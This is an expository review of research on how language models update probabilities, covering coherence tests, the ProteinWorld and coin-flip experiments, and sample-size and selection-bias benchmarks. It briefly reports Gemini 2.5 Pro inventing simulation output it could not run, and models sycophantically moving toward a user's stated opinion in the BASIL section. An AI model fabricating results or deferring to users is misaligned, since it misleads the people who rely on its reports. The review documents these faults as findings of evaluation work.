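In artificial problems, researchers write the rules that produce the evidence, so they can calculate the correct posterior after each new result and compare it with the model's answer. With a real event such as an election, the outcome can make a 70% forecast look better or worse, but it cannot show that the evidence warranted 60%.

Researchers judge a model's updates either by comparing them with a posterior calculated from a prior and likelihoods that the researchers chose, or by checking whether the model's own probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having flu, and states that 90% of people with flu have a fever, as do 30% of people without it. If the patient turns out to have a fever, these numbers imply a posterior of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, so a model that states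 43% is consistent. But if only 60% of people with flu have a fever and the other two numbers are right, the correct posterior is 33%, and the model is consistent but wrong. Consistency is still often the only standard available, because nobody knows the true likelihoods outside artificial problems.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

The simplest consistency test involves no new evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance that someone else would. If the model had to trade at those prices, a bettor could sell it one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if a Democrat wins, and another for 55 cents that pays $1 if anyone else wins. The bettor would collect $1.05 and pay out $1 whoever won. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved in the 1930s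 that a Dutch book can be made against a set of probabilities exactly when they break the rules of probability.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) collected this example in *From Prompts to Posteriors* while testing whether models follow three rules of probability. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, a narrower event cannot be likelier than a wider one that contains it, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. They wrote ten scenarios for each rule, based on ForecastBench questions, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B.

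When each question had its own chat, almost every pairing of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini, for example, gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it. When related questions shared a chat, with the earlier answers visible, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma.

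The rate for separate chats probably overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted every discrepancy, however small, and they sampled the answers with some randomness, so the same question asked twice could get two different numbers. Some of the pairs were also not exact opposites. If Elon Musk resigned from Tesla, he would be neither "removed" as chief executive nor still in the post. But wording doesn't explain the Donbass answers. The rate for a single chat may understate the problem, since a model can pass by subtracting its previous answer from 100%.

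A count of violations doesn't measure how large they are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. They asked 15 models, one question per session, how likely a share's next-day return was to be in various ranges. In one bad case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other. A bettor who bought a third of a ticket on each separate range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would gain 1.1 cents whatever the share did.

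The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

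Betting tests can score a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, which is why Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already proposed one in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. These tests also detect faults that calibration scores miss. According to *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, models that appeared well calibrated still gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

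### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. After each answer, the model states how likely each candidate animal is to fit all the answers so far, and a program scales these numbers to add up to 100%. Separately, the model states how likely a "yes" would be for each animal on each question alone. Multiplying these separate judgements gives the posterior that the model's own numbers imply. The test measures whether the model's stated probabilities are consistent with this posterior, so a model that wrongly thought otters could not swim could still pass.

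In ProteinWorld, the correct posterior can be calculated independently of the model. A program generates fictional proteins with measurable attributes, so memorised facts don't help, and gives the model the exact distribution of every attribute for every protein. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute, and the attributes are independent for any given protein, so the model does not have to account for overlap between results.

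One small case has four proteins with equal priors of 25%. An experiment gives a reading of −1.466 on an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index. Each protein's readings follow a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation σ, and the likelihood is the height of that curve at the reading:

likelihood = exp(−(reading − mean)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

| Protein | Mean | σ | Likelihood | Correct posterior | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning |
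|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.656 | 0.354 | 96.7% | 64.3% |
| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.899 | 0.012 | 3.3% | 35.7% |
| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.457 | almost 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.126 | almost 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Because the priors are equal, each protein's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods, so Xylocorein gets 0.354 / 0.366, or 96.7%. The likelihoods depend on how much each protein's readings vary as well as on how close its mean is. Cryovitin's mean is closer to the reading than Nebulase's, but its readings vary so little that −1.466 is more than ten standard deviations away.

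Without reasoning, Gemma identified the most likely protein and ruled out the right two, but it shifted the odds between the remaining two much too little. The reading is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, which should shift the odds by 14.6 decibans. Gemma's answer shifted them by 2.6. With reasoning on, it wrote out the formula for each protein and gave probabilities of 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

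The full test had five worlds with eight proteins each, and up to six experiments per run. Filbry and colleagues measured the distance from the correct posterior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all hypotheses of

correct probability × log(correct probability / model's probability)

This measure is zero for a perfect match and becomes large when a model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out. In the example, it is about 0.32 with natural logarithms.

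None of the five open models tested updated accurately in either game without reasoning. Every model ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Three of the models had a reasoning mode, which brought the divergence in the simple ProteinWorld close to zero however many experiments had been run. With it, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips and answers that were cut off. The models also tended to recheck a correct posterior for thousands of tokens.

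In Twenty Questions, reasoning made Gemma 4 31B mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But Filbry and colleagues compared token probabilities from non-reasoning models with stated probabilities from reasoning ones, and Kim and Kang found that changing the measure of confidence can change the result by itself. ProteinWorld used stated probabilities throughout, so it provides stronger evidence that reasoning helps.

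In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment gives a noisy reading of several attributes at once. No formula gives the likelihood, so one has to approximate it by drawing thousands of random examples of each protein and averaging how well they fit the result. The table shows one case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had seen two results.

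| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one, so it made up the output. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average attributes and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose correct combined probability was 42%, an error that no later evidence could reverse. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation with a million samples per protein. Across the full set of runs, code brought both the divergence and the performance gap close to zero. Only Gemini took the hard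 test, and not every model invents simulation output, since Gemma recognised that it could not run code.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model still needs an outside program to do its updating. *BED-LLM*, an earlier system, takes only separate probabilities from the model and combines them itself. Three reasoning models given the whole procedure as an instruction identified animals about as well without an outside program.

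### Coin flips and predictable changes of mind

Most other studies report departures from Bayes' rule, some of them on simpler problems. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often began with a biased prior, but after enough flips their predictions broadly followed the Bayesian posterior. Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the error to the priors rather than the updates. The flips also influenced predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

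The updates were not strictly Bayesian, however. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, note that Gupta and colleagues had to discount earlier flips to fit every model they studied, although the order of the flips is irrelevant when a coin's bias is fixed. When Li and colleagues gave three small models 100 flips whose rate of heads changed halfway, the models' predictions also followed the last fifty flips much more closely than the first fifty. Giving recent flips more weight would be sensible if the coin's bias could change, so whether it counts as an error depends partly on whether the model assumes a fixed bias.

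Another test looks for predictable changes in belief. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to raise your probability on average, you should raise it today. Mathematicians call a quantity with no predictable drift a martingale. For example, an observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees six heads in ten flips should give the next flip a 7/12 (58.3%) chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 61.5%, and a tail would lower it to 53.8%. Weighted by their chances of 7/12 and 5/12, these average 7/12, the same as the current belief.

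Falck, Wang and Holmes introduced this test for language models in 2024. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), they found that models violated the martingale property on artificial data, including sequences resembling coin flips. The 2026 paper had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible, and found that its probabilities drifted at first. This drift was unjustified because repeating an answer adds no evidence.

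*Martingale Score* applies the idea to event forecasts, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers. In all three, a higher current belief predicted a further rise, a pattern called belief entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite fault in reasoning models, which overreacted to new results. A model could pass the test without updating well, because a belief that never changes is also a martingale.

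### The number of observations behind a belief

One head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 50%, but the second estimate should be harder to change. One more head should raise the first to 60% and the second to 51%. Li and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction.

They gave models 64 coin flips, either listed in order or summarised as a count of heads and tails, and then added 16 new flips. From the size of the change they calculated how many new flips the old belief was worth. Let π be the share of heads among the old flips, κ the share among the new ones and m the number of new ones. They fitted

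final estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

and took m × a/S as the belief's worth, which they call its weight. (It is a number of observations, unlike the weight of evidence in decibans.) For a Bayesian who starts with no idea of the bias, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the belief is worth 16 × 4 = 64 flips, whether the flips were listed or counted. If half of the old flips were heads, and only 4 of the 16 new ones are, the estimate should fall from 50% to 45%. A belief worth 16 flips would fall to 38%.

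The table shows some of the results when the models answered without reasoning. Every figure should be 64.

| | Heads expected in the next 100 flips: listed | Counted | Chance that the next flip is heads: listed | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

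Nine open models updated on 64 flips as if there were between 20 and 53 when the flips were listed, and between 9 and 151 when they were given as counts. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues chose cases where a model's estimates from the list and the count agreed to within two percentage points, then added the same 16 flips to both. The two estimates moved apart in five of six models. In four of those five, the estimate based on the count moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list, but in Qwen3.8-27B the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far.

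When the new flips continued the old line of text instead of starting a new one, they barely changed the models' next-flip predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability of heads depended on the listed flips and not on a stated bias, while the reverse was true of the estimate the model stated. This may help explain why shown flips outweighed a stated bias in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues.

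Li and colleagues propose that a model works out its estimate afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of its evidence. They altered the internal activations of two 8-billion-parameter models to make them predict as though they had seen a different share of heads. Sixteen new coin flips removed most of this change but a neutral passage of the same length did not, which supports their proposal. The same change survived the new flips in Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, so the explanation may not cover every model.

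When three models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67, whether they were given as a list or as a count. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both forms as close to 64 flips, though Opus's reasoning cannot be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. Such a difference is a practical problem for AI agents that save memory by replacing a long record with a summary, because the summary may lead to the same answer as the record at first but a different one after the next piece of evidence.

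### Updates judged by the model's own numbers

Most statements, unlike coin flips, have no known likelihoods, so *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) takes them from the models themselves. In one example, a speaker says they prefer "social observers", and the question is whether their favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The likelihoods are the probabilities that the model gives to the remark after each author's name. The paper compares the shift in log-odds implied by these likelihoods with the shift the model actually made.

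The models tested were all base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. They updated in the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases, but too little, moving an average of 0.3 to 0.5 units for each unit of expected change. The match between actual and expected change improved with model size. Igoe and colleagues found that models overreacted, but they compared stated probabilities with real biological outcomes, so the two results do not contradict each other.

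A model can also score well by this standard because the test is too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the posteriors of GPT-4o and Claude were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one of its experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the model gave the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives the other hypothesis 100%, whatever the prior, so the experiment hardly measures the size of updates.

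Consistency doesn't always help either. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each was from a Bayesian update, a distance they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian and others followed a learned heuristic, but the heuristics often did better on the task itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities are inaccurate, so exact calculation carries the errors through to the answer. Murphy's forecasting results fit this explanation, since updating in words beat a formula that used the model's own ratings.

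The same standard can help separate flattery from learning. A user's opinion is often real evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily being sycophantic, or too eager to agree. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a prior, the likelihoods of a piece of evidence, and a posterior. It then asked for the posterior again after adding that an unnamed third party expected a certain outcome, and once more with the user ("I") in place of the third party. It measured sycophancy as how much further the posterior moved when the expectation was the user's. Several models showed sycophancy when predicting how conversations would end and when judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. However, users may know more about their own situation than an unnamed stranger does, in which case some of the extra movement would be justified.

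Sycophancy can move a model closer to Bayes' rule or further from it. Suppose a model's own probabilities imply a posterior of 67%. If it states 80% when the user gives no opinion and 88% when the user gives one, the opinion has made an overreaction worse. If it instead underreacts, stating 55% without the opinion and 63% with it, the opinion has brought it closer to 67%, but only because it deferred to the user. Atwell and colleagues found that the effect of sycophancy on error depended on whether a model over- or under-updated.

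*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested only the direction of updates, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Supporting evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. Irrelevant evidence should have changed nothing, but on science questions it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. On school mathematics problems, false evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

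The mathematics result is alarming for users, but it does not clearly violate Bayes' rule, because Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. A model that accepted the false evidence and switched to the answer it supported should have become more confident, and its mistake would be relying on the source.

### Why the results disagree

The use of newer models explains only part of the difference between these studies. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 failed the simple ProteinWorld, as did the older Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. However, the newer models often identified the most likely protein, while the older ones did little better than guess. Reasoning has the clearest effect, because both Filbry and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared the same models with and without it. In both cases the model could write down every number the calculation needed. Open-ended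 questions may not have such numbers, and for those questions *Martingale Score* lists chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, among the factors that make entrenchment more likely. Tools mattered when the calculation was too large to do in text, though the only evidence for this comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The choice of standard explains other disagreements. A model with a biased prior and perfect updates would score well by Gupta and colleagues' standard but badly against an external posterior. Gemma 4 31B calculated exact posteriors within a chat, but with reasoning on, it gave incompatible forecasts in separate chats.

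ProteinWorld gives the model the hypotheses, the prior, the likelihoods and every result so far, and asks for a posterior. The model solves the whole problem again each time, and an ordinary program uses its answer to choose the next experiment. The near-exact results therefore show that models can solve a fully specified problem, but not that they update well when nobody asks them to. In ordinary work, a model must first notice that something is evidence and judge how likely it would be under each hypothesis. The request made a large difference in the coin test, where the three models that valued 64 flips at 58 to 67 after reasoning valued them at 21 to 151 when they answered directly.

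Games are closer to ordinary work because the evidence arises during play. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B estimate an opponent's hand in two-player poker, where the opponent's bets are evidence. Its estimates were slightly closer to a posterior based on the cards alone than to one that also used the bets. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in other strategic games, LLMs' updates agreed less with Bayes' rule as play went on.

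A model may also form a correct belief but fail to use it. In *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) found that larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from accumulating evidence, sometimes matching the Bayesian posterior, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Conversely, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' decisions in medical diagnosis tasks reflected information missing from their stated probabilities, so a poor stated posterior does not prove that the model ignored the evidence.

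## Whether models notice small and unrepresentative samples

In the coin and protein problems, researchers generated the data fairly, so a model could take every result at face value. Someone reading a survey or a medical study has to ask how many cases it covers and how those cases came to be included. A model could handle sample size well and selection badly, because the two require different knowledge. The same formula gives the effect of sample size for births, beads and voters, but the effect of selection depends on how the particular sample came about and often cannot be detected from the numbers alone.

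### The hospital problem

Small samples vary more than large ones. If the true share of something is p, the share in a random sample of n cases typically differs from p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which statisticians call the standard error. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman turned this rule into a puzzle. One hospital delivers about 45 babies a day and another about 15. For a year, each records the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. Which hospital records more such days?

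About half of all babies are boys, so the standard error of the daily share of boys is 7.5 percentage points at the larger hospital and 12.9 at the smaller one. Days when more than 60% of babies are boys are therefore more common at the smaller hospital, where they make up 15% of days, or about 55 a year, compared with 7%, or about 25 a year, at the larger one. More than half of the students in the original study said the two hospitals would record about the same number of these days.

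Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, put the problem to three chatbots. GPT-4 correctly chose the smaller hospital. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, chose the larger one, and their explanation was that it had a larger sample to draw from. All three models are now obsolete, and the test was slight. The models were prompted to imagine being a human without reference materials and to answer without qualifiers, which did little to encourage calculation. Still, the wrong answer was not the usual human one, so the two chatbots were probably not copying a common mistake. They seem to have applied a half-right idea, that larger samples are better, to a question about which sample strays further from the average.

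### Recalling a puzzle or applying a rule

A correct answer to the hospital problem is weak evidence too, because the problem and its solution appear in many textbooks. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave four large models from 2023 and 2024 this problem and two less famous questions that depend on the same rule. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model.

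One of the less famous questions is about young men registering for the military draft. Their average height is 5 feet 9 inches, and each day 25 register at one post office and 100 at another. Which office has more days when the average height is 6 feet or more? The other question is about two urns with the same proportions of red and green beads. The small urn holds 10 beads and the large one 100. You may draw 9 times from the small urn or 15 times from the large one, putting the bead back each time. Which option gives you the better chance of guessing the majority colour?

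The sample from the large urn is more likely to have the same majority colour as the urn, because the large urn allows more draws. Each bead is put back before the next draw, so the number of beads in the urn makes no difference. If 60% of the beads are red, red will be the majority colour in 79% of samples of 15 and 73% of samples of 9. The small urn can seem the better choice because nine draws seem to cover most of its ten beads.

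| Right answers | Hospitals | Heights | Urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4's results look like a sign of contamination, where a model's training text includes the test questions and their answers. GPT-4 passed the hospital problem but failed the urn question, and a model that applied the rule about sample size should have passed both. But the urn question also contains a distraction that the hospital problem lacks, and a model with a weak grasp of the rule might be misled by it without having memorised anything. Neither explanation easily accounts for Llama's results, since it passed the urn question but failed the heights question, which closely resembles the hospital problem.

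The heights question is a poor test. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 3 inches, so even with 25 men, a daily average of 6 feet is five standard errors above the population mean. Such a day is unlikely to occur at either post office in thousands of years. The answer key would therefore mark a model wrong for answering that there is no reason to expect a difference, even though that answer is right in practice.

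Repeating each question 100 times only shows how consistently a model answers it, so the table effectively contains three observations per model, not 300. The trend across models doesn't settle the matter either. Across all ten of their questions about beliefs, Bini and colleagues found that newer models were 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to answer rationally, and large models 24 points more likely than small ones. They suggest that more training data and computing power help a model identify statistical truths. But more training data also means more copies of famous puzzles, so contamination would produce the same trend.

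Reversing the question would help show whether a model is recalling the answer or reasoning. If the hospitals instead recorded the days on which between 40% and 60% of the babies were boys, the larger hospital would record more such days (86% of its days, against 70% at the smaller one), and a model that recited the famous answer would be wrong. Bini and colleagues kept the original wording, as is natural for a comparison with human subjects, so their results can't distinguish recall from reasoning.

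### A study of 43 people or 10,583

A puzzle about sample size makes it clear to the model that sample size matters, but Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, mentioned it only in passing when they described an invented experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. People in the experiment could accept or refuse bets on a coin. Tails won $6, and heads lost between $2 and $7 depending on the bet.

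In one version of the story, the people were loss averse, meaning they gave losses more weight than gains. For example, 60% of them refused to risk $5 to win $6, although that bet gains 50 cents on average. In the other version, 80% accepted the same bet. The prompt described the experiment as either very small, with 43 people, or very large, with 10,583. The model decided which of the bets it would take itself, in 100 separate sessions for each combination of version and sample size.

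Yechiam and Tarabeih used each set of choices to calculate λ, the weight of losses relative to gains. A λ of 1 means equal weight. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 for a possible gain of $6 but refuses a possible loss of $5 for the same gain, its limit lies between the two losses, and λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

| Average λ | Loss-averse people: 43 | 10,583 | Gain-seeking people: 43 | 10,583 |
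|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.218 | 1.257 | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.742 | 1.742 | 0.929 | 0.940 |

Both models followed the people in the story. The size of the experiment had no significant effect on their choices or on how closely they followed the report.

Yechiam and Tarabeih call this mimicry, meaning copying what people reportedly did without working out what the behaviour implies. Another of their experiments shows it more clearly. In the prompt, two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this choice is no evidence of how people feel about Tenits. Yet the models favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when people in the prompt had given up money to get them. In every explanation it gave, GPT-4o inferred a liking for the chosen currency.

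The currency experiment is better evidence of poor inference than the sample-size experiment, because the correct adjustment for sample size is small. When 60% of 43 people refuse a bet, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 10,583 people. But the best estimate is close to 60% in both cases, and a sample of 43 is enough to distinguish a 60% refusal rate from a 20% one. Sample size should mainly have changed how certain the models were about people in general, but the experiment recorded only whether the models accepted each bet.

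Neither sample also gave the models a good reason to copy anyone, since the value of a bet on a fair coin doesn't depend on who else takes it. The models copied regardless of sample size, but this doesn't show that they cannot tell a small study from a large one. A more direct test would ask them for a range that probably contains the true population share, or would cut the small study to three people. The coin-flip experiments of Li and colleagues come closer, because they measured how many observations a belief was worth. In those experiments, models gave 64 flips roughly the right weight when they reasoned, but often a badly wrong weight when they answered directly.

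### How a hospital can create a link between diseases

A reader can usually find a sample's size in the report, but a biased sample may look ordinary. Berkson's paradox is an example. Suppose two unrelated diseases, A and B, each affect 10% of a population of 10,000, and either one makes a person more likely to be hospitalized.

| | People | Share admitted | Patients in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
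| Both diseases | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Only A | 900 | 30% | 270 |
| Only B | 900 | 30% | 270 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

In the population, 10% of people have B, whether or not they have A. In the hospital, 50 of the 320 patients with A have B (16%), compared with 270 of the 351 patients without A (77%). A researcher who studied only the hospital's records would conclude that disease A strongly protects against disease B. The link arises because patients without A were usually admitted for some other reason, most often B. Statisticians call admission a collider, meaning a variable that two others both influence.

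If the researcher knows the admission rates, they can easily correct the data. Each patient with neither disease stands for 100 people, each patient with one disease for 3.3, and each patient with both for 2. Multiplying by these weights restores the first column of the table, and the link disappears. Without the rates, the researcher can still say that the hospital data are no basis for the claim, but only after noticing that everyone in the data is a patient.

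### CausalPitfalls

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) included Berkson's paradox in the CausalPitfalls benchmark, described in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. The benchmark has 15 challenges, each with five datasets of more than 500 cases. The researchers generated the data from causal rules they chose, so they know the right conclusion. One of the Berkson datasets records two diseases and whether each person went to hospital.

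Every challenge also has five versions of its question, each with fewer hints than the last. For Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data reverses within each subgroup, the easiest version names the paradox and the variable that causes it. The hardest version asks only whether a treatment affects an outcome.

An answer on Berkson's paradox gets full marks if it identifies the collider, states that the two diseases are independent, proposes a valid correction such as weighting, and concludes that there is no real link. An answer that identifies the bias but omits the rest gets partial credit, and one that treats the link as real gets no marks. GPT-4o marked the answers. Three doctoral students in statistics re-marked 150 of them, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

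The ten models answered either from the raw data in the prompt or by writing code to analyse it. The main results combine Berkson's and Simpson's paradoxes, so the table cannot show how well the models handled selection alone. Its last two columns average all 15 challenges, most of which concern other problems.

| Share of marks | Both paradoxes, raw data | Both paradoxes, code | All challenges, code, most hints | All challenges, code, no hints |
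|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 62% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 47% | 58% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 26% | 39% | 56% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 37% | 46% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 33% | 40% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 12% | 26% | 8% |

Code helped the stronger models on the two paradoxes, probably because it let them reason about a short summary instead of hundreds of rows. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with code, and Du and colleagues link such losses to programs that failed to run. Without code, scores fell sharply as hints were removed. GPT-4.1 went from 38% with the most hints to 8% with none, and o4-mini from 61% to 18%.

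The unhinted questions are closest to ordinary use, since a user who already knew about the bias would hardly need a warning about it. The low scores suggest that these models could often discuss a statistical problem once someone had pointed it out, but seldom checked for one unprompted. The scores may exaggerate the failure, however, because a response such as "these are all hospital patients, so ignore the link" would show good judgement but still lose marks for not naming a correction.

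A hint has to be specific to help much. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, the share of rational answers to belief questions rose by only about three percentage points. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts written to counter bias with prompts written to encourage it. Accuracy on judgement questions was 4.4 points lower with the prompts written to counter bias than with those written to encourage it.

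The Berkson challenge also lacks a control. All of its datasets contain the bias, so a model that called every sample biased would be right each time. A control matters because a model that has learned the names of famous statistical traps may report them where they are absent. In another example, Du and colleagues gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether these showed a bias in favour of men. According to a careful analysis, the differences within each discipline could be due to chance, and Simpson's paradox did not apply. All of the models they tested got this wrong. Some read the raw percentages as discrimination, and others brought up Simpson's paradox.

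The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and better general ability alone may not fix the problem. *MindScope* (2024) tested 12 models for many biases, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 had the fewest biases overall, but survivorship bias was one of the exceptions. Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which only the cases that lasted are counted, as when someone judges investment funds by the ones still trading.

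### Finding distorted relationships from general knowledge

Some biased samples contain no trace of the bias, so only outside knowledge can reveal it. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such samples in *INCONVENIENT*. They took 200 datasets and set half of each aside as a fair test. A program then picked rows from the other half that made a chosen relationship look stronger or weaker than it is, or reversed, which produced about 15,500 distorted training samples.

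The benchmark mostly tests statistical learners, such as random forests and small neural networks, and no language model makes the predictions. Training on the distorted samples lowered the learners' average AUROC by 0.18 to 0.24 on classification tasks. The size of this drop partly reflects the design, since the researchers discarded any distortion that lowered AUROC by less than 0.1. The failure of the usual safeguard is more informative. Careful analysts check a model's predictions on data held back from training, but here the held-back data had the same distortion, so the check didn't reveal the problem.

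Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested a language model only in a side experiment. They fitted a simple statistical model to each of 300 distorted samples and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature predicts the outcome. They then asked Haiku which coefficients looked most suspicious, given what it knew about the subject. On average, its top five included 37.4% of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random guessing. Haiku did best with exaggerated relationships (42.7%) and worst with weakened ones (32.7%).

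This is some evidence that a small language model can use general knowledge to detect a biased sample, but random guessing is a weak baseline. The researchers ranked the changes by absolute size, and large coefficients have more room to change. A model that just picked the largest coefficients might therefore have beaten chance, especially on the exaggerated ones. Haiku was also told to look for something suspicious, and the researchers didn't test how often it raised false alarms on coefficients from a fair sample.

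Relying on general knowledge can mislead models, as another experiment by Du and colleagues shows. They gave three models data on the health effects of a drink, calling it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name, even when the data showed the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four cases, including the two in which it was harmful. Prior knowledge helps correct for the misleading sample in *INCONVENIENT* but causes errors in the drinks test, where the data are sound. To do well on both, a model would have to judge how far to trust the data, which requires knowing how they were collected.

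### Metacognitive myopia

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler used the term metacognitive myopia for people's tendency to use the data in front of them quite accurately, even in large amounts, while being almost blind to where the data came from and whether they are valid. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It describes a model as a powerful statistical learner whose biases come from processing bad samples accurately. On this account, the model lacks both the monitoring that would detect an unsuitable sample and the control that would correct for it.

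They list five symptoms. Neglect of source validity means that a false statement from an unreliable website influences the model much as a true one would. Susceptibility to repetition means that copied text counts again each time (see the next section). Base rate neglect, as they use the term, includes errors that arise because a question restricts what the model draws on. Suppose the press publishes twice as much praise and twice as much criticism of the governing party as of the opposition. The model's answer will then favour the governing party if someone asks for each party's advantages, and the opposition if they ask for disadvantages.

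The lure of popularity means favoring whatever has more text written about it. For example, a model comparing painters might rank Leonardo da Vinci above Raphael because Leonardo also appears in writing about science. The last symptom is failing to distinguish levels of aggregation, as when a model applies a trend among all regions to a group of regions where the trend is reversed. Scholten and colleagues regard the first three symptoms as well documented. They call the last two exploratory, meaning that they derived both from the theory and that few experiments have tested them.

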